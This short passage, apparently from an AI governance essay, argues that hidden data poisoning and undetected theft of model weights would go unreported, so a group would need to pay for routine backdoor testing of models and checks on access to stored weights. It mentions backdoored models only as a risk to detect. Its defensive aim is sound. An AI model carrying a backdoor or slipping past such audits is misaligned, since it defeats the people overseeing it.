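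Hidden poisoning and undetected theft wouldn't trigger the fast track either, because nobody would have anything to report. The group would have to pay people to look for them, for example by testing models for backdoors and checking access to stored weights every few months, even when nothing seems wrong.
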